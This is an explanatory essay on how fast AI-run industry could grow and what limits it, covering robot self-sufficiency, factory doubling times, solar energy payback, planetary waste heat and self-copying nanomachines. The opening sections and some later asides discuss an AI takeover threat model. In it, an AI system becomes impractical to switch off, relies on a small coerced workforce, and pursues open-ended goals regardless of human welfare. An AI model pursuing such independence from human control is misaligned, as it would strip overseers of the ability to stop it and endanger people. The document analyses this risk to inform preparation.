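| 0 | 8 months | 2 years | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year 5 months | 4 years | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 21 years | 69 years |
| 1 or more | never | never | never |

These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out anything the system would learn while cut off. In practice, the system would use that time to raise R. But a single missing part can reduce R to 0, as when robots can make everything except their own chips and the stock of chips runs out. The products that are hardest to make, and the people who know how to make them, are therefore especially important.

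People would also have to survive the stoppage. Suppose AI runs the farms, the delivery trucks and the power grid. A city might have food for a few weeks, while the system had spare parts for two years. Withdrawing labour would then hurt people long before it stopped the machines, and cutting the power would hurt people as soon as it stopped the machines. Switching the system off becomes impractical once it can run without people for longer than they can survive without it. That could happen well before the system is self-sufficient, and without anyone intending it.

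It might also be hard to tell when that point had passed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, there are many robots, and people still do some jobs. Nobody would be sure how replaceable those people were.

The number of workers an AI needed would matter as much as their skills. At first, it would need specialists such as chip engineers, who are hard to replace. If it knew everything the engineers knew, it could use untrained people instead and give them instructions through an earpiece. Millions of workers would be difficult to bribe or threaten. Cotra warns that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group acting willingly or under coercion could determine whether a takeover succeeded, and a strike by everyone else would not stop the machines.

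## How fast fully automated industry could double

Fully automated industry could grow only as fast as factories could produce more factories. Researchers can estimate that speed today because existing factories already make the parts for new ones, and governments record what each industry uses. The estimates assume that AI and robots can do every job in production. They cover how fast an industrial explosion would go once it became possible, not when it will become possible.

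### What a factory produces and what it costs

The simplest estimate compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment, which economists call physical capital. Value added is what a factory sells minus the materials and parts it buys. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in the form of equipment for new factories, could produce its own replacement in a year. In general,

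doubling time ≈ physical capital ÷ value added per year

Davidson and Hadshar applied this to American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. Dividing capital by value added gives a doubling time of about two years. Their note prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio but must be a slip, because Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) counts about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the whole country.

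They adjust this figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But robots could run a factory day and night, and skilled AI management might speed things up by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked around the clock at twice the pace of an average labourer would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. This estimate is too short because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but if the number of robots is to double every year,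 each new factory has to earn back its cost in one year. After adjusting for this, for the expense of rushed construction and for cheaper AI labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the corrections are guesses and the same note elsewhere gives an estimate of a few years for the first doublings. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. American manufacturing is also a poor stand-in for an industry that copies itself, since it includes breakfast cereal production and excludes mines and power stations.

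### Binder's method

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gets around that last problem by using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Other official records list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Together, these data show how much of each industry's output is needed to expand production in every industry.

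Each industry's output has three uses in this calculation. Other industries use up some of it as materials, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For every dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry needs, D the replacement equipment, and B the whole stock of buildings and equipment. The value of g that balances the equation is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

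An example with two industries and invented numbers shows what the equation does. One industry makes machines and the other makes steel.

- Each dollar of machines takes 50 cents of steel.
- To produce a dollar's worth a year, the machine industry needs $1 of machines and the steel industry needs $2.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year. To do so, it uses $100 of machines and buys $50 of steel, and the steel industry needs another $100 of machines to make that steel. The total stock is therefore $200 of machines. Each year, $20 of the new machines replace those that wear out and the other $80 add to the stock, so the economy grows at 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4 a year. This growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 0.4, or 1.7 years.

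If every machine runs twice as many hours and wears out no faster, the same output needs only $100 of machines. Of the $100 of new machines built each year, $10 replace worn-out ones and $90 add to the stock. The growth rate rises to 0.9 per year, for a doubling time of about nine months. Working hours therefore strongly affect the doubling time, and Binder gives separate results for different schedules.

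### Binder's results

With free labour and present working hours, the American tables give a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. The next table adds one complication at a time. "Wartime hours" means every plant runs day and night but still stops for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical maximum in which plants never stop.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate at wartime hours | Doubling time at wartime hours | Doubling time with no stops |
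|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing at a realistic cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Substantial consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Including the cost of robots and computers slows growth surprisingly little. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body and a computer server that can replace more than a hundred workers. The server figure comes from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would double every year and a half. Binder, writing as djbinder in a forum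 discussion, accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expected those costs to fall before long.

Robots and data centres matter little because they would account for only about 2 percent of output. Most of a fast-growing economy would be heavy industry. Machinery would rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20.

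Delays matter more, because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla, by comparison, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The final row assumes that people consume nearly half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest.

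Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries, using coarser tables, to check whether the United States was unusual. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data look distorted, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the rate for the United States was 0.54.

The method can miss bottlenecks in small, essential products. Even with 398 industries, each entry averages over many goods, so one that is hard to make can be hidden in a larger category. When a reader asked whether chip production would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long production times by starting more chips. He added that he hadn't investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck of this kind. The tables cover what chip factories buy and own but not what their engineers know,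 so the calculation assumes that AI already has that knowledge.

### The slow start

Those rates apply to an economy with the right mix of industries, which no present economy has. In the two-industry example, if $150 of the $200 of machines are in steelworks and only $50 are used to make machines, the economy can produce only $50 of machines a year. Of these, $20 replace machines that wear out, so growth is 15 percent instead of 40, however much spare steel there is.

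The American economy has a similar problem because it has many shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools. In the second part of his series, Binder modelled how quickly this could change, using a simpler version of the model with 71 industries. He reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factory employment might also rise during the boom.

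After two doublings, this economy would be about four years behind one whose energy use had doubled every year from the start. Governments could use that time, but the growth would also look like an ordinary, very welcome investment boom.

### Offices, old steel mills and cheap machines

The first two parts of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that robots do exactly what workers do now, in the same kinds of buildings with the same equipment. Part 3 drops that assumption but still uses only methods that exist or once existed. Its central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

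The most dependable saving comes from removing things that companies need only because they employ people, the largest of which is offices. With delays estimated separately for each industry, cutting this overhead raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Bringing average plants closer to the best helps a little.

Cheaper, less durable equipment could help more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold in thirty years, so there is no point in building a machine to last that long. Companies could also use more robots and less specialized equipment, since robot labour would cost about 8 percent of today's wages. All of these changes together give 1.28 to 1.41.

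Binder also raises his estimate by allowing older production methods. The growth rate he calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive machinery. If labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a great deal of equipment. For up to 97 comparable products, he let the calculation choose the cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other savings, this raised the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

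These last figures are much less reliable than the 0.59 from Part 1. A tonne of aluminium is the same product today as it was in 1947, but many machines have changed, so comparing them relies on inflation-adjusted prices. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of scarcer resources for the new mix of methods.

### Experience curves

If methods stopped improving, the doubling time would stay the same. It would shorten if machines took less work to build, since a robot that takes half as much work to build can copy itself in half the time. In most industries, costs fall with practice. Economists describe this with an experience curve, which relates a product's cost to the total amount produced.

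Davidson and Hadshar collected curves showing how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is two to ten doublings in the energy industries, about three for the economy as a whole, and a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. The only figure they found for robots, one doubling, came from an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

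Suppose growth starts at one doubling a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The thirteen doublings that separate humanity's present energy use from the sunlight reaching the Earth would then take less than six years instead of thirteen. If costs halved only after every five doublings, the thirteen doublings would take a little over eight years.

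Delays limit this acceleration. Part 3 includes a simple model of an economy in which every machine takes T years to install. The equipment that arrives today left the factory when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate g is lower than the rate b that the economy would have without delays:

g = b × e^(−gT)

With a construction delay of half a year, b = 1 gives growth of 0.7 a year. Making machines four times as productive raises growth to 1.7, and making them sixteen times as productive raises it only to 3.2. Productivity gains therefore have diminishing returns unless factories are also built faster, and some steps are hard to speed up. Concrete needs time to harden, and new chip factories need time to reduce their defect rates.

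### Rats and fruit flies

Davidson and Hadshar also estimated how fast doublings might eventually become. They assumed that people had built about 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each. Reaching that limit takes thirty doublings. If costs halve after every five doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days. If they halve after every three, it falls to a few hours. If they halve after every one, it falls to less than a second, which is clearly unrealistic for robots.

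Animals provide a more cautious comparison. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build anything complicated. They treat days or weeks as a reasonable estimate of the shortest time in which a robot population could double with very advanced technology, perhaps using machines built on a tiny scale.

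Small things tend to reproduce faster. A reader commenting on Part 3 estimated that shrinking a machine shop and its products to a fifth of their normal size would cut its doubling time to about five weeks, because most industrial processes would run five times as fast. The tiny machines could later build full-sized ones.

Flies and rats show that a complicated object with a brain can copy itself quickly. But a rat's doubling time leaves out the field, the tractor and the season needed to grow the grain it eats. The doubling time of an industry that made everything it needed would have to include producing such inputs. Plants and algae start from sunlight and simple chemicals, and the fastest algae double every few hours, but as Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, they cannot generate electricity or hold up a large structure.

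| Estimate | Doubling time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods at present hours, free labour | 1.1 years | Records of existing industries |
| Wartime hours, with robots, delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years | The same records, plus assumed costs and delays |
| Leaner and older methods | 4 to 8 months | Old and new records, plus rough engineering estimates |
| Experience curves carried forward thirty doublings | Days, hours or less | Extrapolation far beyond present production |
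| Rats and fruit flies | Six weeks to a few days | Analogy with animals |

Only the first row is based on measurement, and even that row depends on the assumption that industry can run without workers. A doubling time of one or two years is a serious engineering estimate, but one of a few days is a guess about technology that nobody has designed.

### Objections that would delay growth

Slow adoption is the easiest objection to accept, since companies take years to reorganize around a new technology. Binder replies that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That seems right for estimating the eventual risk, but a few years could matter a lot to a government that needs time to prepare.

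Scarce metals would also slow growth, at least at first. Among the important ones, copper has the most constrained supply. Mined ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. Part 1's appendix estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent, which would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 percent, copper is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and it makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Binder calculates that declining ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

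His estimates stop at a tenfold increase, which is just over three doublings. Thirteen doublings would be an 8,000-fold increase, and there is far too little known copper for that. Industry would have to run almost entirely on abundant elements such as iron, aluminium and silicon. That may be possible, but nobody has worked out how it would affect the doubling time.

Oil would run short even sooner, after about one doubling of the world's buildings and equipment. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, at the prices expected in 2030, would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 before any allowance for delays. In the table of results, costlier mining and fuel lower the rate only to 0.70, so a doubling time of 1.2 years is optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. According to Part 4,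 switching to today's solar panels has an even larger effect with the leaner methods of Part 3, reducing the rate from 1.15 to 0.48.

Samuel Hammond, an economist, raises a more theoretical objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He was responding to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, who reviewed the arguments that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. If machines replace all labour, standard models reduce to

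output = A × capital^α

where A stands for technology. When α is exactly 1, twice the machines give twice the output, and growth can continue at the same rate forever. When α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades. Hammond calls this a knife edge, and expects AI to bring a dramatic but temporary burst of growth.

A temporary burst of rapid growth might be enough to support the runaway argument. Suppose an economy reinvests everything, its equipment never wears out, and it starts out doubling once a year. Thirteen doublings take 13 years if α is 1, about 21 years if it is 0.9, and about 67 if it is 0.7. A value slightly below 1 slows growth only moderately over the next few decades, but drastically in the long run. Binder's method effectively sets α to 1, because it treats a doubled economy as two copies of the original. Scarce land and ore would lower the value, but nobody knows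 how far.

Hammond also points out that new ideas are getting harder to find. By one well-known estimate, research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. This counts against endless acceleration but does not affect Binder's basic result, which assumes no research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

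### Objections that could prevent it

Tasks that resist automation are a more serious problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a chain of tasks in which each one is essential, so that the weakest link limits the total. A simple case with two tasks is

output = 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts done of each. If both are 1, output is 0.5. If machines do a million times as much of the first task while people do the same amount of the second, output rises only to about 1. Even an infinite amount of the first task would no more than double the total.

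Jones and Tonetti fitted a much fuller model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. The results are preliminary and depend on a measure of past automation that they call "heroic", which they obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

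Binder replies that production could still grow twentyfold if people had to do one task in twenty, and that someone would have automated that task by then. But a twentyfold increase is only a little over four doublings, so if the last task proved impossible to automate, industry would stall far short of thirteen doublings. Even if people had to do only one task in a thousand, it would stall after about ten. This limit applies only if the task is essential to heavy industry. A shortage of babysitters wouldn't stop a steelworks, though it could hold down economic growth as usually measured.

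The argument about weak demand also depends on what people are measuring. Hammond argues that production needs consumers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, output would exceed what people wanted, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty cities. He adds that a planet made of diamond contributes nothing to GDP if nobody values it. Binder instead measures physical output, and notes that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times what the world now makes. Governments might also keep building factories for military power.

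Limited demand could well stop growth in an economy that existed to serve consumers, probably after several doublings. It would not stop a misaligned AI that controlled production and had an open-ended goal, because the AI would use the factories to pursue that goal and would not need to sell anything.

Regulation could delay growth, but only a lasting ban in every country able to build the machines would prevent it. Binder repeats in Forethought's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that competition makes such restraint unstable, and Part 1 quantifies the pressure. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would have twice the production of the second after two years. Hammond thinks that present institutions could not survive anything like this pace, and that forecasting it means forecasting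 massive violations of property rights. That might be a reason to expect political upheaval more than slow growth, although upheaval can also slow growth by closing factories.

The lowest forecasts come from people who do not expect full automation soon. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the following decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that put the figure at 0.7. RAND, a research organization, modelled 2025 to 2045 and found that adopting AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's analysis essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. By late 2026 that assumption had already proved badly wrong. But Acemoglu could still be right about the next few years, since better AI has not yet produced many robots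 that do useful work.

In his introduction to a forum copy of Moorhouse's post on the same podcast episode (2026), Vasco Grilo accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks Binder's analyses reveal very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and doesn't estimate the chance of reaching it. Part 1 concedes that a prediction of slow growth may be right if it is really a prediction that full automation won't happen.

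Any probability estimate relies on judgement. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. It used "explosive growth" to mean about 30 percent a year, slightly slower than the slowest case in Binder's table of results. At 30 percent a year, thirteen doublings would take about 34 years.

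## Energy supply and waste heat on Earth

Factories need power, and building power stations takes energy. The energy payback time is the time a power system needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day, its payback time would be ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, and everything else they needed were free, the stock of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day. In general,

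growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, which for this panel is about a week.

### Electricity from today's panels

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses payback times to explain why today's solar panels would slow growth in his leaner economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, lengthening the doubling time from seven months to 17. Power generation from large solar farms would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, by far the longest of any industry he lists. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the needs of every other industry would lower the limit to 0.48.

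Better energy technology would increase growth only up to a point. Binder finds that if energy were free, the fossil-fuelled version of this economy would grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15. The industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit its growth.

### A power system built to last one year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. A fast-growing economy doesn't need panels that last that long, so Binder asked how quickly a power system could generate the energy used to build it if every part had to last only a year.

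He chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and damage the climate, and wind and hydroelectric power are too limited in scale. Nuclear fission needs large plants that take a long time to build, and fusion would probably need even larger ones.

His panel is a thin plastic film that unrolls across the ground and is held down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, slightly more than the same area of office paper, and takes about 4.1 million joules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make it in about 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day.

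Cables, converters, transmission lines and batteries take much more energy than the film. The batteries in the design turn iron ore into iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. They waste nearly half the electricity that goes into them. Lithium-ion batteries waste much less but need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, counting factories and delays |
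|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daylight only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daylight only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Batteries save energy over long distances because a line that carries power only in daylight must be thick enough for the midday peak, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line carrying a steady current.

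The last column is longer because factories also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes as much energy to build as passes through it in 16 days. If the cell runs for decades, that cost is negligible. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average machine is less than three weeks old and has had little time to repay anything. For the 1,000-kilometre design with batteries, Binder's calculation comes down to

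g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 is the payback time in days if factories cost nothing, and the 154g is what the factories add, which increases with the speed of growth. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories lengthens this to 16 days.

The doubling time changes little under slower assumptions. With a delay of up to twelve days on every transport link, all four designs still double in about ten days to a month. If factories had as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days. The least believable inputs are the construction times, which Binder asked the AI model Claude to estimate. Its estimates were two to three weeks for most factories and up to five weeks for the hottest ones. But even if every factory took 168 days to build, as Tesla's did in Shanghai,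 the same equation would give a doubling time of about a month.

Some of the technology doesn't exist at scale. Nobody mass-produces solar cells with two layers of perovskite, though the best laboratory examples convert 28 percent of the light that hits them. The film would also have to keep moisture away from the cells for a year outdoors. One of the catalysts in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but a simpler one would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55 to about 50 percent. The design also assumes plenty of robots to lay the film and string the cables.

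This makes a strong case that energy need not prevent growth much faster than a doubling every one or two years, the rate estimated for present methods. It is much weaker evidence that a whole economy could double in weeks. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to assess from basic physics.

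### When materials and land run short

The film needs several fairly uncommon elements. The table compares known reserves of them with what the 1,000-kilometre system would need at three sizes. The largest, 6,000 terawatts, is roughly what panels covering all the Earth's land would supply.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts | Needed for 6,000 terawatts | Known reserves |
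|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

Caesium and iodine would run short before 100 terawatts, which is little more than two doublings from the 19 terawatts humanity uses now. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it would be more expensive, and Binder expects that other versions of the perovskite layer could be made without caesium. Known tin reserves would supply only half the tin needed for 1,000 terawatts.

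Binder's figures suggest that copper would become a problem before solar panels covered most of the land, although he writes that it would happen only then. Known reserves would run out at about 1,100 terawatts, with less than a fifth of the land covered, and the larger estimate of all identified copper would last to about 1,700 terawatts. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. These quantities cover only the power system, so the factories and robots using the electricity would need more.

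Land sets a firmer limit. Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would need to cover about 475,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Spain, to match present human energy use. Covering every continent, including all farmland, would allow about eight doublings of that energy use. More efficient cells would add less than one more doubling, since even an ideal two-layer cell could convert only 46 percent of sunlight. Further growth would require panels on the sea, nuclear power or collectors in space.

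### How much industry would heat the planet

However industry gets its energy, the planet has to radiate the waste heat into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from a simple balance between the energy a planet receives and the energy it radiates:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

- T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero.
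- ΔT is the warming.
- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface of the Earth.
- S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre.
- A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.

The formula divides by 4 because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun. Averaged over its whole surface, the Earth absorbs (1 − 0.3) × 1,360 ÷ 4, or 238 watts per square metre. The power of one quarter appears because a body's radiation increases with the fourth power of its temperature. The planet must therefore receive about 8 percent more energy to warm by 2 percent.

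Humanity's waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. For 6 K of warming, the temperature would have to rise from 288 to 294 K:

(294 ÷ 288)⁴ = 1.086

The planet would need about 20 watts per square metre (8.6 percent) more than its current 238. That is 500 times present waste heat, which would have to double nine times to reach it.

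| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Doublings from today | Time at 2 percent growth a year | Time if energy use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 9 | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 K | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals | 42 | 10 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 K | The planet starts losing its oceans | 170 | 12 | 420 years | 12 years |
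| 85 K | The average surface temperature reaches 100 °C | 430 | 13 | 470 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam take the biodiversity threshold from computer models in which species depend on one another, so one extinction leads to more. It is less certain than the heat stress threshold, which depends on how well a mammal's body can cool itself, but the two are only about one doubling apart. The 42 K threshold is the moist greenhouse, at which a lot of water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and can escape into space. Losing the oceans this way would take an extremely long time, and people would be dead long before then.

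Warming would take more than a century to rise from 6 K to 42 K at 2 percent annual growth, but only three years with yearly doubling. Cutting waste heat by 90 percent would delay each threshold by 3.3 doublings, or 116 years at the slower rate and just over three years at the faster one.

The physicist Tom Murphy calculates in *Limits to economic growth* that if energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses this result to show that such growth can't continue. He expects energy use to level off or fall long before heat becomes a problem, because fossil fuels are limited and population growth is slowing. Those are good reasons to expect restraint from a human economy, but neither would much constrain self-replicating machines that ran on sunlight or fusion.

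### Why solar power heats the Earth less

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is extra heat. Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel on the ground would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space.

If P is the solar power that the panels absorb and Aₚ is the fraction of light they reflect, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

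extra heat = P × (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ)

For a perfectly black panel, Aₚ is 0 and the extra heat is 30 percent of the power absorbed. Real panels add more heat per unit of electricity because they convert only part of what they absorb. If 200 watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of desert that reflects 30 percent, a panel that reflects 10 percent absorbs 40 watts more than the bare ground would. If the panel delivers 40 watts of electricity, it adds one watt of heat to the planet for each watt delivered. On dark ground such as forest, it would add almost no extra heat. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases three watts of heat for each watt it delivers.

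Ground-based solar power can also add only so much heat, since it can't absorb more sunlight than arrives. In the same model, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K. Covering only the land would warm it by 8 or 9 K, which is probably an overestimate because clouds account for much of the Earth's reflection and would still be there. So panels on the ground could make much of the Earth uninhabitable, but the extra sunlight they absorb couldn't cause a moist greenhouse on its own. That would take nuclear power or energy sent down from space, which have no such limit.

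### What the simple model leaves out

The equation treats the planet as a single surface with one temperature. It leaves out convection and holds the atmosphere, clouds and ice fixed. Balbi and Lingam expect the real warming to be greater, because warmer air carries more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. They checked the equation against detailed climate simulations of the continental United States and western Europe with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat. The equation gave 0.36 K of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in the simulations.

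The gap could be larger for the whole planet. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, would eventually cause about 3 K of warming. That is about two and a half times the response in the equation. If waste heat caused as much warming per watt, the planet would reach 6 K of warming sooner, by more than one doubling of waste heat.

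The oceans would have the opposite effect, delaying warming because they take time to heat up. The delay hardly matters at 2 percent growth. With yearly doubling, it would put off 6 K of warming by about a year and a half, according to a rough calculation that counts only the top 100 metres of the sea. The two omissions therefore partly cancel in the fast case, and the dates in the table could be wrong by a year or two in either direction. The delay could be dangerous for people who rely on measured temperatures, because by the time the sea had warmed noticeably, industry would already be releasing enough heat to cause much more warming.

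Nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas proposed a far lower limit in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), estimating that the Earth could safely take at most about 10¹⁵ watts of heat, less than six doublings above present energy use. In Balbi and Lingam's equation, that much heat causes only about 0.6 K of warming. Freitas wanted to preserve the present climate, and he noted speculation among climatologists that twice as much heat could melt the polar ice caps. His limit would allow each of ten billion people about ten kilograms of constantly working microscopic machines.

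People disagree about whether engineering could raise the limit. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and even moving the Earth further from the Sun. Freitas rejects giant sunshades because they would devastate plant life, but that objection would not apply to an AI system that had no use for plants. If it blocked all sunlight, it could release 238 watts of heat per square metre, more than twelve doublings' worth, without changing the average temperature, though the surface would be dark and almost lifeless. All three suggest moving industry into space as the way to keep growing without ruining the Earth.

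Machines can stand more heat than people. If they could work on a planet with an average temperature of 127 °C, they could release about 650 watts of waste heat per square metre, only five doublings beyond the 6 K threshold. Even an industry run without regard for living things would therefore have to stop growing on Earth at around the fourteenth doubling, unless it found a better way to get rid of heat.

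### Machines that consume living matter

The fastest imaginable growth on Earth would come from microscopic machines that copy themselves using plants and animals as raw material, a scenario usually called "gray goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to quantify this "ecophagy", or eating of the environment. Living matter would suit such machines because it supplies both carbon to build with and energy to run on, while ordinary rock has little of either.

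An earlier design for a general-purpose molecular factory would take about 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Freitas estimated that a simpler machine of about 70 million atoms, built only to copy itself, might take 100 seconds. At that speed, and ignoring every other limit, a single machine and its descendants could convert all life on Earth into more machines in about two hours.

Other limits would slow this down. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would take about a month to spread around the globe, but releasing them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs Freitas considered also need more sulphur than living things contain, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though other designs might need less sulphur.

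Heat is the hardest limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules. Most of the heat would come at the very end, because the last doubling converts as much matter as all the earlier ones combined. The faster the machines worked, the hotter the Earth's surface would become. The last doubling would take at least 12 days if the average surface temperature stayed below boiling point, and about four months if it was kept to about 27 °C. Limiting the warming to about 4 °C, which Freitas considered roughly the threshold for immediate detection, would make the conversion take about 20 months.

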